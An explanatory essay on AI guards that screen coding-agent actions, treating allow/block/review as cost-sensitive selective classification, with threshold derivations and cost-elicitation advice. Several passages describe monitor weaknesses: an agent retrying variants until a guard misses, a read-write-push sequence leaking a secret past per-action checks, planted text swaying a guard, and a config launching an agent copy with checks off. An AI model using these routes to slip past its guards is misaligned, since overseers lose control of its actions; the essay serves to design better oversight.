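# When an AI guard should act: selective classification with unequal error costs

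## The decision an AI guard makes and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and making payments. An AI guard is a second program, often also a language model, that checks each action the agent proposes before the action runs. The guard can allow the action, block it, or pass the decision to someone else. Researchers have studied this kind of choice since the 1950s, first as classification with a "reject option" and later as selective classification. In both, a program sorts cases into classes but may decline to sort the ones it is unsure about.

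Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the guard in the AI company's coding agent, describes a typical case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. It can be stored locally, on the programmer's own machine, or remotely, on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern that matched the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

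The user may have wanted exactly that, or they may have wanted only a tidier laptop, and the remote branches may hold a colleague's unfinished work. If the guard allows the command, it runs and may be impossible to undo. If the guard blocks it, the agent gets a refusal and has to find another way, such as deleting only the local copies. If the guard sends it to review, the user or a slower, more careful model decides whether to run it. Anthropic's guard is meant to block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have had only the local branches in mind.

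All three options exist in products that people use daily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of the company's plans start under this guard from 14 August 2026. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for approval. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, bring back manual approval. Users can also write rules that require their approval for particular actions, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these rules still apply when the guard is on.

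### Six outcomes

From here on, an action is *dangerous* if it should not run without approval, and *safe* otherwise. Whether an action is safe depends on its context. The same delete command is safe when the user has named the remote branches and asked to delete them. An action is either safe or dangerous, and the guard can make three decisions about it, so there are six possible outcomes.

| True state | Guard allows | Guard blocks | Guard sends to review |
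|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | **False allow**: the action runs | Correct block | Useful review, if the reviewer catches it |
| Safe | Correct allow | **False block**: the agent must retry or give up | **Needless review**: someone spends time approving it |

The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions that the guard allows. The *false-block rate* is the share of safe actions that it stops. A needless review is less serious than either error because the action still goes ahead after a short delay, and it should be counted separately. Needless reviews can be very common. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and considers most of those prompts likely to concern safe, routine commands.

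The two errors usually differ a lot in cost. In Claude Code, a false block typically causes one retry. The agent reads the refusal, reconsiders, and usually finds another path. After a false allow, the team can lose its branches. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that editing the agent's next sentence can't undo a deleted record or a triggered payment, and that in a long task an early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later. The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false allow divided by the cost of a false block.

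A guard's designers can nearly always buy fewer errors of one kind with more of the other. Anthropic's guard works in two stages. A fast filter, under instructions to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own staff and missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. A second stage then reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, the false-block rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. (The set of dangerous actions had only 52 members, so the miss rates are rough.)

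### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a guard because dangerous actions are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that allows every action is 99.9% accurate but stops none of the dangerous ones.

Accuracy is even more misleading when it is used to compare the do-nothing guard with other guards. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous (an assumed rate, not Anthropic's figure) and apply Anthropic's measured error rates. The do-nothing guard lets all 100 dangerous actions through and is 99.9% accurate. The full two-stage guard lets 17 through and wrongly stops about 400 safe actions, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The fast filter alone lets only about 7 through but wrongly stops about 8,500 safe actions, for an accuracy of 91.5%. Accuracy therefore ranks the guard that allows everything first and the filter that catches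 the most danger last. This happens because accuracy counts a missed action that deletes a branch and a wrongly stopped command that has to be retried as one error each, and safe actions are so much more common that wrongful stops dominate the total.

Some tests of agents have a related flaw. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding that current graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

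### Deciding only some of the cases

Review changes the problem, because the guard no longer has to be right about everything. It has to be right about the actions it decides by itself, and it has to decide enough of them to be worth running. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). For a case x, f(x) is the class that the classifier would choose, and g(x) is 1 if it commits to that choice and 0 if its output is "don't know". Two quantities then describe how well the pair does:

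- coverage = E[g(x)], the share of cases that the classifier decides
- selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)], the average loss among the cases it decides

Here E is the average over all cases, y is the true class, and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. A guard that answers "don't know" sends the case for review.

We can illustrate this with ten invented actions. The guard gives each one a *risk score* from 0 to 100, where higher means more suspicious. A *threshold* is a score at which the guard's decision changes.

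| Action | Risk score | True state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a settings file | 2 | Safe |
| 2. Run the tests | 4 | Safe |
| 3. List the remote branches | 7 | Safe |
| 4. Edit a source file | 12 | Safe |
| 5. Delete a local branch the user named | 25 | Safe |
| 6. Install a package the project does not list | 40 | Dangerous |
| 7. Restart the test server | 55 | Safe |
| 8. Delete the old remote branches | 70 | Dangerous |
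| 9. Delete a folder of build output | 80 | Safe |
| 10. Upload an access token to an outside site | 97 | Dangerous |

With a single threshold at 50 and no review, the guard allows the first six actions and blocks the other four. It makes three errors, falsely allowing the package (6) and falsely blocking the restart (7) and the build folder (9). The guard does better with two thresholds and a review band between them, allowing actions below the band and blocking those above it.

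| Scores sent to review | Coverage | Errors among decided actions | Selective risk | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold at 50) | 10 of 10 | 1 false allow, 2 false blocks | 30% | 0 |
| 50 to 85 | 7 of 10 | 1 false allow | 14% | 2 |
| 30 to 75 | 7 of 10 | 1 false block | 14% | 1 |
| 30 to 85 | 6 of 10 | None | 0% | 2 |

The two middle rows have the same coverage and the same selective risk when every error has a loss of 1. But one of those guards let an unknown package onto the machine, and the other made the agent retry a harmless deletion. Their selective risks differ once ℓ gives the worse error a larger loss. With a loss of 10 for a false allow and 1 for a false block, the average loss per decided action is 10/7 for the band from 50 to 85 and 1/7 for the band from 30 to 75. Most of the difficulty in applying selective classification to guards comes from having to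 choose the ratio between these losses.

The widest band makes no errors, but only because of how the ten hand-picked actions happen to line up. In general, a guard can keep reducing its errors by deciding fewer cases. In their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call a model inadequate for practical use if it decides nearly every case but is often wrong, or if it is nearly always right because it hardly ever decides.

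They also separate two reasons for abstaining, and guards run into both. In *ambiguity* rejection, the available evidence does not settle the answer. More training data may not help, because the deciding information can be missing from the model's input. In the branch case, for example, the delete command does not show which branches the user meant. Anthropic deliberately removes the agent's own messages and tool outputs from what the guard reads, so that neither the agent nor an attacker who plants text can use them to sway the guard. As a result, when the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the guard cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

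*Novelty* rejection is for cases unlike anything in the training data, such as a command for a tool released last week. A band of middling scores may not catch these cases. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a model that has learned only to separate the classes carries no information about how familiar a case is, so it can give an unfamiliar command a confidently low score. Catching such commands requires a separate check.

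*Prevalence* is the share of actions that are dangerous, in a test set or in live use. It is 3 in 10 in the toy example and probably far lower in practice. Prevalence affects how likely a blocked action is to be dangerous, even when the guard stays the same. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate, about 99 of every 100 blocked actions are dangerous at a prevalence of 3 in 10, but only about 17 of every 100 are at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

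Scores are *calibrated* when they work as probabilities, so that about 10% of the actions scored 10% are dangerous. A raw risk score of 70 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of danger. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the score rank cases sensibly, which is enough to find a threshold that meets a chosen error rate on labelled data. Calculating a threshold directly from the error costs, however, requires a probability.

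### Where the framing comes from

The reject option began in character recognition. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, so that the best system was the one with the lowest expected cost. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The 1957 paper took the character style and the noise statistics as given, but far less is known about what a coding agent will propose next.

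El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the current name, selective classification, and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach. One of their results is discouraging for anyone who wants a guard that never errs. With linear classifiers, a common and simple kind, a learner can guarantee zero errors on some distributions of cases only by rejecting every case. This holds even though their setting is "noise-free", meaning that every case has one correct label and some function available to the learner would get all of them right.

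Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. Their method takes a trained image classifier and a target error rate, and finds a threshold on the classifier's confidence that meets the target with high probability. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while classifying almost 60% of the images (an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five). They chose a target error rate over Chow's costs because costs are often hard to state. For an autopilot, for example, it is hard to decide what cost to assign to handing control back to the driver. An agent guard has the same problem, and a target error rate only postpones it when one error is so much worse than the other, as the two middle rows of the toy example show.

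The application to agent guards is recent. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a guard for coding agents as a selective classifier with unequal error costs. He claims no new mechanism and credits the earlier literature for each of the ideas. He contributes an open-source guard and a set of measurements. The guard either allows an action or sends it to a person, and never blocks one itself. Coverage is therefore the share of actions it allows, and every error among them is a false allow. Labellers can mark an action as safe, as needing approval or as one to block outright, and Turan counts the last two as dangerous.

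Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that selective prediction doesn't transfer directly to agents because researchers developed it for single-step tasks, while an agent's uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. Turan concedes a version of this point with an example in which an agent reads a secret, writes it into a public file, and then publishes the file. Each step can look acceptable alone, so a guard that scores one action at a time can allow all three. No choice of threshold fixes this unless the score for the last step takes the earlier ones into account.

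### When the true state is itself a judgement

Both tables of outcomes above include a "true state", but it is not clear who could determine it for the branches. One engineer may think it obvious that an agent must ask before it touches a shared server, while another may find the question a nuisance. Turan makes this disagreement central to his account of guards. He says it matters where the judgement is "subjective with delayed outcomes", and his examples are gating agent actions, making borderline calls in content moderation, and sorting security alerts. It does not matter where the truth eventually comes out, as with bank fraud, because one can then score the guard and the human reviewer against what happened and use whichever predicts better.

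The condition limits the problem of disputed labels but doesn't change the rest of the framework. A bank's fraud filter also faces unequal error costs and needs thresholds and sensible probabilities, but its labels are more reliable.

A single coding agent will propose some actions that raise questions of fact and others that raise questions about what the user meant, so this distinction doesn't neatly separate one kind of guard from another. A program can check in seconds whether a file has a backup. Only the user knows whether they meant the remote branches, though in live use the guard can ask. The people who label a test set months later can't ask, so they have to decide among themselves what the user would have wanted from only the request and the command.

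## The rule for allowing, blocking or asking

For each action, the guard should make the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability that the action is dangerous, A the cost of a false allow, B the cost of a false block and R the cost of a review. Correct allows and correct blocks cost nothing.

The example from here on uses A = 500, B = 5 and R = 1. The unit is one review, so a false allow is as bad as 500 reviews and a false block is as bad as five. The cost ratio A/B is 100. These figures are illustrative, and finding real ones is a separate problem.

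### With two options

Take a guard that can't ask anyone. If it allows the action, there is a probability p that the action is dangerous, so the expected cost is pA. If it blocks, there is a probability 1 − p that the action was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)B. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p)B < pA, which rearranges to p > B/(A + B)

In the running example, the costs put the threshold at 5/505, or 0.99%. The guard should block even an action that has a 98% chance of being safe, because its 2% chance of harm is above the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

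Elkan also notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change any decision. With two options, a designer needs only the cost ratio k to set the threshold, which is 1/(1 + k). A guard that blocks at 50% treats the two errors as equally costly.

### Adding review

Now suppose the guard can also send the action to a reviewer who is always right. A review then costs R whether the action is safe or dangerous. Allowing is cheaper than review when pA < R, and blocking is cheaper than review when (1 − p)B < R. This gives two thresholds:

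- allow when p < R/A
- block when p > 1 − R/B
- send to review in between

In the running example, the guard allows actions below 0.2%, blocks those above 80% and asks about those in between, which is the review band. The table gives the expected costs for five actions.

| p | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest | Cheapest if review is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1 | Allow | Allow |
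| 0.5% | 2.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Review | Allow |
| 5% | 25.00 | 4.75 | 1 | Review | Block |
| 30% | 150.00 | 3.50 | 1 | Review | Block |
| 90% | 450.00 | 0.50 | 1 | Block | Block |

Most of the gain comes from actions like the one at 5%. Without a reviewer, the guard has to block many actions that are almost certainly safe, because allowing a harmful action is much worse than blocking a safe one. With a reviewer, it can ask about them instead. It also asks about actions between 0.2% and 0.99%, which it would otherwise have allowed.

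The review band exists only if the lower threshold is below the upper one:

R/A < 1 − R/B, which rearranges to R < AB/(A + B)

In the running example the limit is 2,500/505, or about 4.95. To see where this number comes from, go back to the guard with two options. Its worst case is an action at exactly 0.99%, where allowing and blocking both have an expected cost of 4.95. For any other value of p, one of the two is cheaper than that. A review that costs more than 4.95 can't beat the automatic decision even in the worst case, so there is no action worth sending. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, showed that once the review cost passes this limit, the best classifier is an ordinary one with two options. (He calls the limit the harmonic mean of the two error costs. It is actually half of the harmonic mean.)

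### What moves when the costs change

| Costs | Allow below | Review | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 500, B = 5, R = 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% to 80% | 80% |
| A doubles to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% to 80% | 80% |
| R rises to 3 | 0.6% | 0.6% to 40% | 40% |
| R rises to 4.9 | 0.98% | 0.98% to 2% | 2% |
| R rises to 5 | 0.99% | No band | 0.99% |

Doubling A halves the lower threshold and leaves the upper one alone. At the upper threshold, the guard is choosing between blocking and asking, and with a perfect reviewer neither of these lets a dangerous action through. The cost of a false allow is therefore irrelevant there. For the same reason B has no effect on the lower threshold. (Without review, doubling A would move the single threshold from 0.99% to 0.50%.)

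Changing R moves both thresholds. Raising it from 1 to 3 lowers the upper one, for blocking, from 80% to 40%. In Pietraszek's simulations, the cost he set for abstaining also had a large effect on how many cases the classifier declined to decide. He concluded that the method is hard to use when people have to guess that cost.

The thresholds also depend on which reviews have a cost. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the general rule with six separate costs, one for each combination of true state and decision, so a needless review can have a different cost from a useful one. Turan, for instance, assigns a cost of 1 to sending a safe action to a person and 0 to sending an action that needed approval. If we set the cost of all useful reviews to 0 in the running example, the lower threshold barely changes, but the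 upper threshold rises to 100%. The guard then has no reason to block an action unless it is certain to be dangerous, because asking about a dangerous action has no cost.

We can also use the formulas to calculate what a guard's two thresholds imply about its designer's view of the costs. If the guard allows below t and blocks above u, then R/A = t and R/B = 1 − u, so the cost ratio A/B is (1 − u)/t. The widest band in the earlier ten-action example ran from 30 to 85. If those scores were real probabilities, the implied cost ratio would be 0.15/0.30, or one half. That band made no errors on the ten actions, but it would be the right choice only for someone who thinks a false block is twice as bad as a false allow. I expect many hand-set bands imply costs that their designers would reject, since 30% sounds like a cautious place to start asking.

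Recent guards offer the three decisions, but they don't set the boundaries between them this way. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a fine-tuned guard that chooses between executing, asking and refusing. Operators adjust it with a single threshold, which they set by hand and may need to tune by trial and error in a new setting. A single threshold is awkward because a change in A should move only the lower boundary, and a change in B only the upper one.

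*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a system with a fourth decision, which is to allow the action but give the agent feedback. The system runs several checks on the same event and takes the most restrictive verdict, ranking blocking above asking for confirmation. This is predictable and needs no further model to combine the verdicts. However, it treats blocking as the safe choice whatever the costs, and false blocks become more common as the number of checks grows. Ten independent checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of safe actions would block about 3.9% of them in total. An expected-cost rule would instead combine the evidence from all ten into one p and then decide once.

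### Chow's rule and the single confidence cut-off

If both errors cost the same (A = B), the two thresholds are symmetric about one half. Let c be the review cost divided by the error cost. The guard then allows below c, blocks above 1 − c and asks in between. The band for asking exists if c is below one half. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

Chow's rule is usually stated in terms of confidence, meaning the probability of the more likely class. The classifier answers if its confidence is above 1 − c and abstains otherwise. One cut-off is enough when both kinds of error cost the same, because the expected cost of answering then depends only on the confidence. When the costs are unequal, it also depends on which answer the classifier gives. In the running example, allowing an action that is 90% likely to be safe has an expected cost of 50, while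 blocking one that is 90% likely to be dangerous has an expected cost of 0.5.

Suppose a designer uses a single confidence cut-off anyway. There are two natural ways to set it.

- They could set it from the cost of a false block. Then c = R/B = 0.2 and the cut-off is 80% confidence. The upper threshold is correct, but the guard now allows everything below 20%, which is a hundred times too high. An action at 19% goes through at an expected cost of 95, when asking would have cost 1.
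- They could set it from the cost of a false allow. Then c = R/A = 0.002 and the cut-off is 99.8% confidence. The lower threshold is correct, but the guard now asks about actions between 80% and 99.8% that it should simply block. Each of these wastes less than one review.

If a product has only one confidence setting, it should be based on how harmful a false allow would be. The drawback is that reviewers have to look at many obviously dangerous actions.

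*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the single cut-off for language-model agents. An agent makes a prediction and either acts on it or hands the task to a human. It should hand over the task when its confidence is below 1 − (escalation cost / error cost). For a perfectly calibrated agent, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost. The model has only one error cost, so it suits an agent whose mistakes are all about equally bad, but some of a guard's mistakes are worse than others.

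A single cut-off can still work with unequal costs if it is set on expected cost instead of confidence. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) have the classifier find the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss is more than the cost of abstaining. A guard using this rule asks whenever the smaller of pA and (1 − p)B is greater than R, which gives the same two thresholds on p.

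A designer who can't put a number on R can instead set a maximum selective risk and decide as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues also proved that a cut-off on expected loss solves both problems, as it does when R is known, with a random choice if necessary for cases that fall exactly on the cut-off. A team that promises to decide 95% of actions automatically has therefore implicitly chosen a value for R, even if no one has calculated it. The team still needs A and B, because the expected loss depends on them.

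### The same rule as a three-way decision

Researchers in rough set theory reached the same formulas from a different starting point. A rough set describes a category whose membership can't be fully determined from the available information. It sorts objects into a positive region (certainly in the category), a negative region (certainly outside it) and a boundary region (everything else). Decision-theoretic rough sets replace certainty with probability thresholds calculated from the error costs.

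Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, set this out for three decisions, which are to accept, reject or defer. They write each loss as λ with two letters. The first letter is the decision (P for accept, B for defer, N for reject) and the second is the truth (P if the object is in the category, N if it isn't). The classifier accepts above α and rejects below β, where

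α = (λPN − λBN) / [(λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)]

β = (λBN − λNN) / [(λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)]

For a guard, let the category be "dangerous actions". "Accept" then means accepting that the action is dangerous, so it corresponds to blocking. A false block costs λPN = B, a false allow costs λNP = A, deferring costs λBP = λBN = R, and the two correct decisions cost 0. Substituting these gives

α = (B − R)/B = 1 − R/B and β = R/A

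A third parameter, γ, is the threshold between accepting and rejecting when those are the only two options, and it equals B/(A + B). Liu and colleagues show that whenever α is greater than β, γ lies between them, inside the review band, so the rule does not need it. Adding a perfect reviewer can therefore only make a guard allow less and block less.

In their case study, an oil company can drill, walk away, or pay for more analysis, and the revenues and costs differ from field to field. With a 35% chance of oil, the company should analyze one field further, because 35% falls between that field's thresholds of 16.7% and 40%. It should walk away from another field with the same chance of oil, because 35% is below both of that field's thresholds, 46.2% and 52.2%. A guard may likewise need different thresholds for different kinds of action. A 1% risk may be fine for a command that edits a local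 file under version control but far too high for one that moves money.

### Learning the decision without the full probability

To apply the rule, the guard only needs to place p in one of three ranges. In the running example, these are below 0.2%, between 0.2% and 80%, and above 80%. An action with a 5% chance of being dangerous and one with a 60% chance both go to review, so the guard doesn't need to tell them apart.

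Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, turn this observation into a method. A cost-sensitive classifier is trained with different penalties for false positives and false negatives. If the penalty is α for a false positive and 1 − α for a false negative, the best possible classifier answers "positive" exactly when p exceeds α. (This α is unrelated to the rough-set threshold.) Changing the penalties therefore changes the value of p at which the classifier switches its answer, without requiring it to output a probability.

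They train two such classifiers, one that switches at c and one that switches at 1 − c. The system answers "positive" if the second classifier does, answers "negative" if the first does, and abstains otherwise. They prove that two ideal classifiers combined this way reproduce Chow's rule exactly.

Their setting has equal error costs, but the argument carries over to a guard by training the classifiers at R/A and 1 − R/B instead. In the running example:

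- The first classifier switches at 0.2%. In training, missing a dangerous action counts 499 times as much as flagging a safe one. The 499 is A − R, the extra cost of a false allow over a review.
- The second classifier switches at 80%. In training, flagging a safe action counts four times as much as missing a dangerous one. The 4 is B − R, the extra cost of a false block over a review.

The guard allows an action if the first classifier doesn't flag it, blocks it if the second one does, and otherwise asks. The second should never flag an action that the first has let pass, but imperfect classifiers sometimes conflict in this way. Charoenphakdee and colleagues abstain when their classifiers conflict, and sending such actions to review seems right for a guard too.

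Researchers developed the cost-sensitive method because large neural networks often give bad probability estimates. In tests with several classes, a standard network that abstained when its confidence was low performed almost the same at every rejection cost, because it was overconfident and failed to reject ambiguous cases, even after a correction meant to fix the overconfidence. The cost-sensitive method did particularly well when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. In those tests, one version of the method, trained with a loss that can't produce probabilities, beat the alternatives in most cases.

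I don't think these results transfer easily to guards. The rejection costs in the experiments ran from 0.1 to 0.4, so the most extreme lower threshold was 10%, fifty times the 0.2% in the running example. To learn where p crosses 0.2%, a classifier needs many examples from a region where only one action in 500 is dangerous. People also mislabel agent actions in ways that are harder to handle than random flipping. Finally, a new estimate of A or R means retraining the classifier, while a guard with a calibrated p only needs a new threshold.

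### What the rule assumes

The derivation treats p as known. Hu assumes that all the probability distributions are known exactly, but concedes that this may never be true in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. For a guard, errors in small values of p do the most damage. If an action has a 1% chance of being dangerous and the guard estimates 0.1%, the guard allows it at an expected cost of 5, when a review would have cost 1. If the true probability is 60% and the guard estimates 30%, its decision is the same as it would have been with the correct value. Converting a raw score into a usable p therefore depends mostly on getting the small values right.

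The rule also assumes that the costs are known and that they add up across actions. In a long task with 500 actions, each with a 0.19% chance of being dangerous, the guard allows all of them because the total expected cost is 475, while reviewing them would cost 500. If the actions are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them is dangerous. This risk is acceptable under the rule because two false allows count as exactly twice as bad as one. But if a single false allow can end the project, the guard should be stricter in long tasks than the rule implies.

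The derivation assumes a perfect reviewer, and R covers only the cost of asking. If the reviewer misses some dangerous actions, the expected cost of review rises above R, and the band narrows from both ends.

Finally, the rule treats each action as independent, but in practice a guard's decision affects what the agent does next. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the guard looks at the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and one proposed action. If it blocks the action, it sends back a short explanation and the agent proposes another from the same state. The task fails if the agent runs out of attempts. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) notes that a guard's decision is not the final outcome, since a block can redirect the agent to another way of doing what the user authorised.

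Retries limit the harm from false blocks, but they also give a dangerous action more than one chance to get through. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for its full guard. If an agent kept proposing variations on the same dangerous action and the guard's errors were independent, at least one variation would have a 43% chance of getting through within three attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because a guard that catches the first version will tend to catch the next. Still, the miss rate measured on single actions can be well below the rate at which a persistent agent eventually gets a dangerous action through.

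### When only the sequence is harmful

The independence assumption fails worst when no single action is harmful, as in Turan's example of the agent that reads a secret (say, an access token), writes it into a public file and publishes the file. A coding agent usually publishes with a push, which uploads a project's changes to a shared server. Coding agents routinely read configuration files, write to project files and push changes, so each step gets a low p on its own.

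Suppose an agent makes 10,000 pushes, 15 of which would publish a secret. A guard that sees only the push command can't tell these 15 from the rest, so it should give each push a 0.15% probability of publishing a secret. This is under the 0.2% threshold, so a perfectly calibrated guard allows every push, including those 15. The expected cost is 15 × 500 = 7,500. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would send all 10,000 pushes to review, at a cost of 10,000. Allowing every push therefore has the lowest expected cost, given what the guard can see.

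The guard needs a different p, the probability that this push is dangerous *given what the agent did before it*. A guard that saw the agent read the token and write it into a public file might set p at 95% for that push and block it, but set p close to zero for an ordinary push. If it identified all 15 dangerous pushes, the cost would fall from 7,500 to almost nothing, with A, B and R unchanged. It wouldn't have to block the read or the write, as long as nothing leaves the machine before the push.

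Turan leaves this to systems that examine whole sequences, such as Trajectory Guard, which looks for anomalies in an agent's series of actions as it runs. Giving a guard more history brings back the risk of planted text, a risk that led Anthropic to withhold tool outputs from its guard. A guard without tool outputs may see that the agent opened a file but not that the file contained a token.

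## Putting costs on the errors

The costs in the running example (500 for a false allow, 5 for a false block and 1 for a review) are invented. A team building a guard has to get its own figures from the people who would suffer the losses. Few of them can say how many refused commands would be as bad as one deleted database, but most can answer a narrower question, and a rough answer is often enough.

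### Asking the owner

Medicine has a method for comparing how bad two errors are. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of those ten would be unnecessary, so the doctor thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor should therefore biopsy any patient whose risk is above 10%.

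The same approach works for a guard:

1. List the types of action the agent can take.
2. For each type, judge whether the loss can be undone, how far it reaches and who bears it.
3. Ask the person who bears it how many needless blocks they would accept to prevent one such loss. The answer is A/B. Then ask how many actions they would look over to catch one dangerous one. That answer is A/R.
4. Record the lowest and highest answers they would defend.
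5. Work out the guard's decision at both ends of the range, and go back to the owner only if the decisions differ.

In the first step, command names are a poor guide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`. In one folder, this command deletes a project's old build files and compiles the project again. In another folder, with a different build script, it also deletes the source code and the project's history. Claude Code's guard now gets some of the context it needs to tell such cases apart. According to Anthropic, it receives a project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination.

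For the second step, a team could borrow Anthropic's severity scale. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale ranks losses but doesn't give their costs. A loss that scores 10 may be thousands of times worse than one that scores 5.

Whether a loss can be undone depends partly on the guard's design. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there, and shows a separate model what changed. If that model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. On their own benchmark, which hides the harm inside scripts and other tools, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with Caper, against at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper discards the snapshot once a command is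 approved. If a team kept it for a day instead, the only loss from a wrongly allowed deletion would be the time spent restoring the files. A snapshot can't recall data that has left the machine, so Caper runs commands with outside network access turned off.

An error may harm someone other than the user. In the branch example, the user bears the cost of a false block, but a colleague may lose work after a false allow. A developer answering alone would probably set A too low.

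The table shows possible answers for four types of action, using invented figures. They are based on a review time of ten seconds, so 10,000 reviews take about 28 hours. B stays at 5.

| Action type | A, in reviews | Allow below | Decision at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a scratch file | 1 to 4 | 83% to 25% | Allow |
| Delete a local branch that has a copy on the server | 20 to 100 | 5% to 1% | Allow or review |
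| Delete a colleague's remote branches | 200 to 2,000 | 0.5% to 0.05% | Review |
| Delete rows from a production database | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.01% to 0.0002% | Review |

The owner's highest estimate for the production database is fifty times the lowest, but both lead to the same decision. Only the local branch needs further discussion. A team can run the same test on a week of logged actions by counting how many decisions change between the lowest and highest estimates.

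Estimating p stops being useful in the last row, because no guard can tell a 0.01% chance of danger from a 0.0002% chance. In practice, every production deletion therefore goes to a person. Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Deployed guards already use distinctions like this. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, published some of the default rules of Claude Code's guard. The rules let the agent delete local files in its working folder, but this permission doesn't cover irreversibly destroying files that were already there.

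### What a false block costs

Designers often treat B as close to zero. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard that looks for confidential data in what developers send to coding agents. The guard blocks whenever something goes wrong, including when its classifier takes more than ten seconds to respond. The paper's justification is that a missed leak is irreversible, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer."

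A single block may cause little disruption. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff describe a guard for Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions in their illustrative snapshot, 720 needed a check and the guard denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. They don't say how many of the seven were false blocks. A block is more disruptive when no one is there to answer. When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic's software ends the process after three blocks in a row, so a task left running overnight would be unfinished in the morning.

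The larger cost comes when users get tired of being interrupted and turn the checks off. Anthropic published figures on this in August 2026:

- 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips the permission prompts.
- 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
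- Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same thing, since a Python script can do almost anything.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour at OpenAI. Frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the enforced limits. A "sizable minority" in the company's internal traffic allow every command that begins with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

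This evidence is limited because both companies were promoting an automatic guard as the solution, and neither ran an experiment to test whether friction caused the behaviour. Some people may use bypass mode inside a sealed test environment where little can go wrong. The figures also describe users tired of permission prompts, which are reviews rather than blocks. Nobody has published the rate at which false blocks lead people to switch a guard off, so a designer has to guess it.

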